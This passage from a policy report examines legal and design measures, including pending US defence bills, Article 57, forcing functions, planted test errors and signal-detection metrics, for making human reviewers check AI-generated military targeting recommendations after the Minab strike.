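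Much of this definition suits a weapon in flight better than a database. An officer using Maven can stop a proposed strike at any moment but may not know that the record behind it is wrong. For targeting platforms, the requirement to keep target-selection data may therefore be more useful than the power to intervene. A more practical weakness is that the testing provisions rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds.

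The House version identifies decision-support software more clearly than the Senate version does. Its Section 1524 would bring target development, weapon selection and engagement recommendations under a revised Directive 3000.09, with requirements on testing, training, traceability and human intervention that the Pentagon would write. The Senate text is more detailed. A compromise could keep that detail and the House's better description of the software, or lose both.

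Neither version sets a minimum review time or requires reviewers to have independent evidence. Just Security finds the same gap in the separate bills that senators introduced in May and June. One of them, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review. This provision comes closest to addressing the problem of overdue records at Minab, where commanders reportedly set alerts aside. An extra review helps only if someone has a duty to resolve the doubt before the strike.

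Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is narrower. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) proposes bans on the use of AI in three areas: launching nuclear weapons, certain domestic surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. According to Just Security, the defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" if their error rate was no higher than a human operator's. The Senate version of the act includes all three bans but drops the waiver. None of the bans would make it illegal for an officer to approve a strike from a recommended list.

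None of the 2027 provisions had become law by mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. After the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain and named spending and Iran as the main obstacles.

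### Is a responsible human enough?

Those who think existing law suffices can point out that it never lets a commander blame the software. States remain responsible for their attacks, and so do individuals where the law provides for it. A rule that applies to every tool also avoids arguments about what counts as AI. Article 57 covered the error at Minab, which was in an old record, but a law limited to AI might not have.

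Critics reply that a person can be legally responsible for a decision without having controlled it. Witnesses made this case on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. They warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, has warned that approval could become "a mere formality", the Arms Control Association reports. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require enough time and information for "genuine judgment".

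The critics have the stronger argument about preventing mistakes. Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so an officer who sincerely believed incorrect information on a screen may be guilty of nothing, and neither may the analyst who trusted the record or the contractor who displayed it. The state would still be responsible, but none of them would learn from that what to check next time. Still, the critics have not shown that the duty in Article 57 is too weak, since "everything feasible" is more demanding than anything in the pending bills. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone met that duty, and specific rules on time and records could make that possible.

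New rules could also make matters worse if they required only a set number of approvals. A requirement that two people approve every target is easy to audit, but the second person may simply copy the first.

### What an investigator would need

Each rule requires proof of something different.

| Rule | What an investigator would have to establish | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Planners could have made a further check and did not | Planning dates, staff numbers, available images, reasons for the timing |
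| Directive 3000.09 | The software is part of a covered weapon system, and its users lacked appropriate judgment over force | The Pentagon's classification, the link to the munition, design reviews |
| Political Declaration | Users or approvers did not understand the system's limits | Course content and results of exercises with wrong outputs |
| UN draft text | The state did not try to detect or correct automation bias in using an autonomous weapon | Measured catch rates and what commanders changed afterwards |
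| Civilian-harm plan | Staff left out a required assessment or ignored its result | Requests to specialists, their advice, the commander's reply |
| Senate Section 1647, if enacted | The commander could not understand the context or intervene | Target-selection data, training files, override logs |

To judge compliance with Article 57, the investigator would need the evidence as it stood before the strike. A database corrected after the strike would make the mistake look either impossible or obvious. A saved copy of the approver's screen would help, as would a record of when each person opened the underlying images.

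The Pentagon probably does not always keep enough records to answer even simpler questions. According to the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians. Yet a spokesperson told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in one strike there that February. Both answers could be true if the records were incomplete, because finding no trace of the software rules out its use only if the software reliably leaves one.

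In a March letter to Hegseth, reproduced in part in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), more than 120 House Democrats asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the Minab target and at what point people review AI output. The Pentagon could truthfully answer "yes" to the first question even if an officer had only compared the coordinates with the record. To apply Article 57, an investigator would also have to ask what the officer checked the record against and what newer evidence was available.

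## Measures meant to make reviewers check

An officer with a legal duty to verify a target can still approve it in a hurry without opening the evidence. Psychologists and regulators have proposed changes to the screen, the team and the training that might lead officers to check. Most experiments on these measures involved students, online workers or doctors, so they are better evidence of which measures can work than of how much each would help a targeting cell.

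### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who reads the label "naval facility" before looking at a satellite image may look only for signs of a naval facility. The software could hide the label until the reviewer has recorded what the building appears to be. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test of several such designs on 199 online workers in the United States, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the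 suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no suggestion | 64% | 48% |

A strike reviewer only has to reject a wrong target, so the last row matters most here. It means people rejected 52% of wrong suggestions, up from 36%. But overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared at once. In a targeting cell, the equivalent would be rejecting more good targets.

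The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. On the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, the forcing designs significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking.

A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 targets would add a little over eight hours of staff time. In public demonstrations of Maven, the software draws a yellow box around an object before anyone judges what it is. A military could hide just the label at the final review, since hiding every box would waste the software's ability to search hours of video. An analyst who had to describe the building in Minab before seeing its label might have noticed the football pitch.

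### Written reasons

Software can also refuse to register an approval until the reviewer types a reason for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) classes such prompts as forcing functions, which began as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in aviation and medicine. It reports that making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance, but it appears to be describing *To Trust or to Think*, which did not test this.

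*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. A reminder also failed in Skitka's second flight experiment, where the half of the students who saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the automated aid made as many errors as the others.

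If reviewers had to write a reason for each target, and each reason took a minute, a list of 1,000 targets would need nearly 17 more hours of staff time. Tired reviewers could also paste in "matches the record" each time. Requiring a reason only from someone who overrides a warning would take less time. Commanders reportedly overrode a warning before the Minab strike, and a written reason would at least have given investigators a record of the commanders' thinking.

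### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers add explanations partly so that users can spot faulty reasoning. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy. Explanations that were too technical, or even too simple, could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

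*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Showing a strike reviewer two dated images of the same compound side by side might meet that condition. A paragraph on why the site resembles a naval base would not, because the reviewer would still have to find the evidence behind it.

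The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores, which take only a moment to read. In the meal experiment, adding a score made no significant difference. A badly calibrated score, like the Air Force program's, which was too high, could do harm.

### The age and source of each piece of evidence

A targeting platform could show when someone last confirmed each fact and where it came from. How much this would help depends on why reviewers fail to act on contrary evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Showing dates and sources puts the evidence in front of reviewers who would not have looked for it, but does little for those who would ignore it.

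American forces already use such warnings for old images in collateral damage estimates and for overdue target records. Commanders reportedly overrode warnings like these before the Minab strike, and they might have ignored a more prominent date too.

Locking an overdue record until an analyst has compared it with a recent image would be a stronger measure than labelling it with its date. The comparison might take an hour, however, while displaying a date takes almost no time. Maven's new function for rechecking intelligence could do part of the search, but an analyst would still have to resolve any doubt it raised.

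### A second reviewer with independent data

EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first reviewer's decision and having both judge the case without knowing what the other decided. Judging independently prevents the first reviewer's decision from influencing the second.

In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many errors as individuals. But both members of a pair watched the same display, and the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. The result is evidence against adding another person to the same screen, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer with other evidence would help. Skitka also cites an experiment in which people had to spot flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone, probably because each relied on the others.

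Israel's prewar target bank reportedly required two independent sources for each entry, whereas vetting by American intelligence agencies is optional. At Minab, repeated reviews had already failed to correct the database, so having another person check the same record probably would not have helped.

A second full review doubles the staff time, but it doesn't have to double the delay if both reviewers work at the same time. A military could also reserve the second review for sites where a mistake would kill many civilians.

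### Known errors in the queue

Airport security screeners look at thousands of harmless bags. To keep them alert, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into their X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, though it gives no figures for how much the technique improves detection.

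Planting errors in the target list addresses the loss of vigilance that comes with accurate software. In the earlier example, where each check took ten minutes and 1% of targets were wrong, a reviewer found one error per 1,000 minutes of work. Planting 20 errors in a list of 1,000 targets changes that to one per 340 minutes and adds 200 minutes of checking, about 2% of the workload.

It is unclear whether any armed force plants test errors in live strike lists. Doing so would be dangerous, because a reviewer could miss a planted record and a unit could then attack it. It would be safer to use a closed copy of the database, where staff could mix test records with real ones without telling reviewers which were which. Planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a school in an old naval compound listed as a military target. If the fakes are crude, reviewers will learn to spot fakes rather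 than real errors.

### Training and accountability

Training produced the clearest improvement in Skitka's experiment. Students who learned about commission and omission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce the number they followed.

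Even the successful training had no effect on omission errors. Such training might help a reviewer reject a wrong label but might not help staff who assume a record is sound because Maven raised no alarm. The students also began their flights soon after the lesson, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasts for months. The West Point cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is weaker evidence for training, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to it.

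CSET recommends qualification standards for users, and new ones when a system changes. It points out that car owners often learn about new automated driving functions from written notes sent with a software update. Maven's move from Claude to other language models could justify retesting its users. CSET also recommends consistent interfaces and regular policy reviews. It repeats earlier criticism that Patriot training relied on "rote drills" and neglected judgment. These recommendations come from case studies, so they have less support than Skitka's result.

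Doubting a machine does not by itself protect civilians. CSET quotes a 1991 Navy manual that warned Aegis crews their identification friend or foe equipment might be faulty, but the same passage told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a benefit among 52 undergraduates in a simulated combat identification task. Students whose decision aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this gap disappeared among students held accountable.

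What reviewers are accountable for may matter more than whether they are accountable at all. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits, managers set quotas for debt notices, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. A military reviewer judged by how many targets are ready by morning also has a reason to approve them quickly.

### Measuring review with 100 planted errors

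Approval rates and seconds per target are easy to collect but are poor measures of review quality. EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk system in 95% of cases, but that figure alone does not show whether they checked its advice.

A test with known answers is much better. Suppose a command gives each team 1,000 records, 100 with planted errors and 900 describing good targets that analysts have verified. The results below are invented.

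| Team | Planted errors caught | Good targets rejected | Approval rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 90% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% | 0 | 1.3 |
| C | 90 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 69% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Two independent reviewers like A, either of whom can reject | 84 of 100 | about 78 of 900 | 84% | 2.4 | 0.2 |

Teams A and B approve the same share of targets, but B rejects good and bad targets at the same rate, so its review works no better than choosing at random.

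The last two columns use measures from signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies to people working with AI advice. Sensitivity is how well reviewers distinguish wrong targets from good ones. The criterion is how reluctant they are to reject anything. If H is the share of planted errors they reject and F is the share of good targets they reject, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

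criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

Team C catches far more errors than Team A because it rejects more targets of every kind, not because it is better at telling good targets from bad. A commander might want C's caution for fixed sites near homes and A's greater readiness to approve for launchers in open desert. The two independent reviewers are better at telling good targets from bad because the second reviewer brings new evidence.

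With 100 planted errors, A's catch rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. An average can also hide a serious weakness. For example, A might have caught 45 of 50 errors that were visible in the picture but only 15 of 50 that came from old records.

To find out why reviewers miss errors, the command can also record their judgments before they see the software's recommendations. Suppose team A first identifies 75 of 100 planted errors but rejects only 60 of those after seeing the recommendations. The team deferred to the software on 15 errors and missed the other 25 from the start. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the share of correct answers that people keep after seeing wrong advice, which here is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. More training about automation bias might help with the 15, but catching the other 25 requires better evidence or more skill.

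A command could get similar information without changing the operational software, by testing reviewers in an exercise with and without the machine's advice, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists.

### When delay costs lives

Commanders have a good reason to resist extra checks. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes a militant commander, responsible for many coalition deaths, who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. An hour-long second review could let him escape and kill again. The essay also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

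If the only aim is to minimise expected deaths, a check is worthwhile when

chance the target is wrong × chance the check catches it × deaths from a mistaken strike

exceeds the deaths that the delay is likely to cause. For a building with an overdue record, suppose these figures are 5%, 80% and 100 deaths. The check saves four lives on average, and waiting an hour may cost none. For a launcher in the desert, suppose they are 1%, 80% and five deaths. The check then saves 0.04 lives on average, while a 30% chance that the launcher escapes and kills ten people costs three. Checking every target equally would waste time on the launcher that the building needs.

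This is the case for concentrating checks on targets with old records or civilians nearby. Minab would have met both conditions. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, support this approach on philosophical grounds, arguing that commanders can treat human judgment as a finite resource. If 200 of 1,000 targets meet either condition, 20 analysts could spend an hour on each of the 200 in ten hours, while doing the same for all 1,000 would take them 50 hours.

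The approach depends on knowing which records are doubtful. The car near Barisha appeared on live video, so an alert for old evidence would not have helped its occupants. The EDPS recommends sampling risky or uncertain cases more heavily, but warns that reviewing a sample after the decisions take effect can be too late to prevent harm. Before planned strikes, staff could check every high-risk target and a random sample of the rest. If the sample contained many errors, the command would know that its definition of high risk was too narrow and could still hold the remaining strikes.
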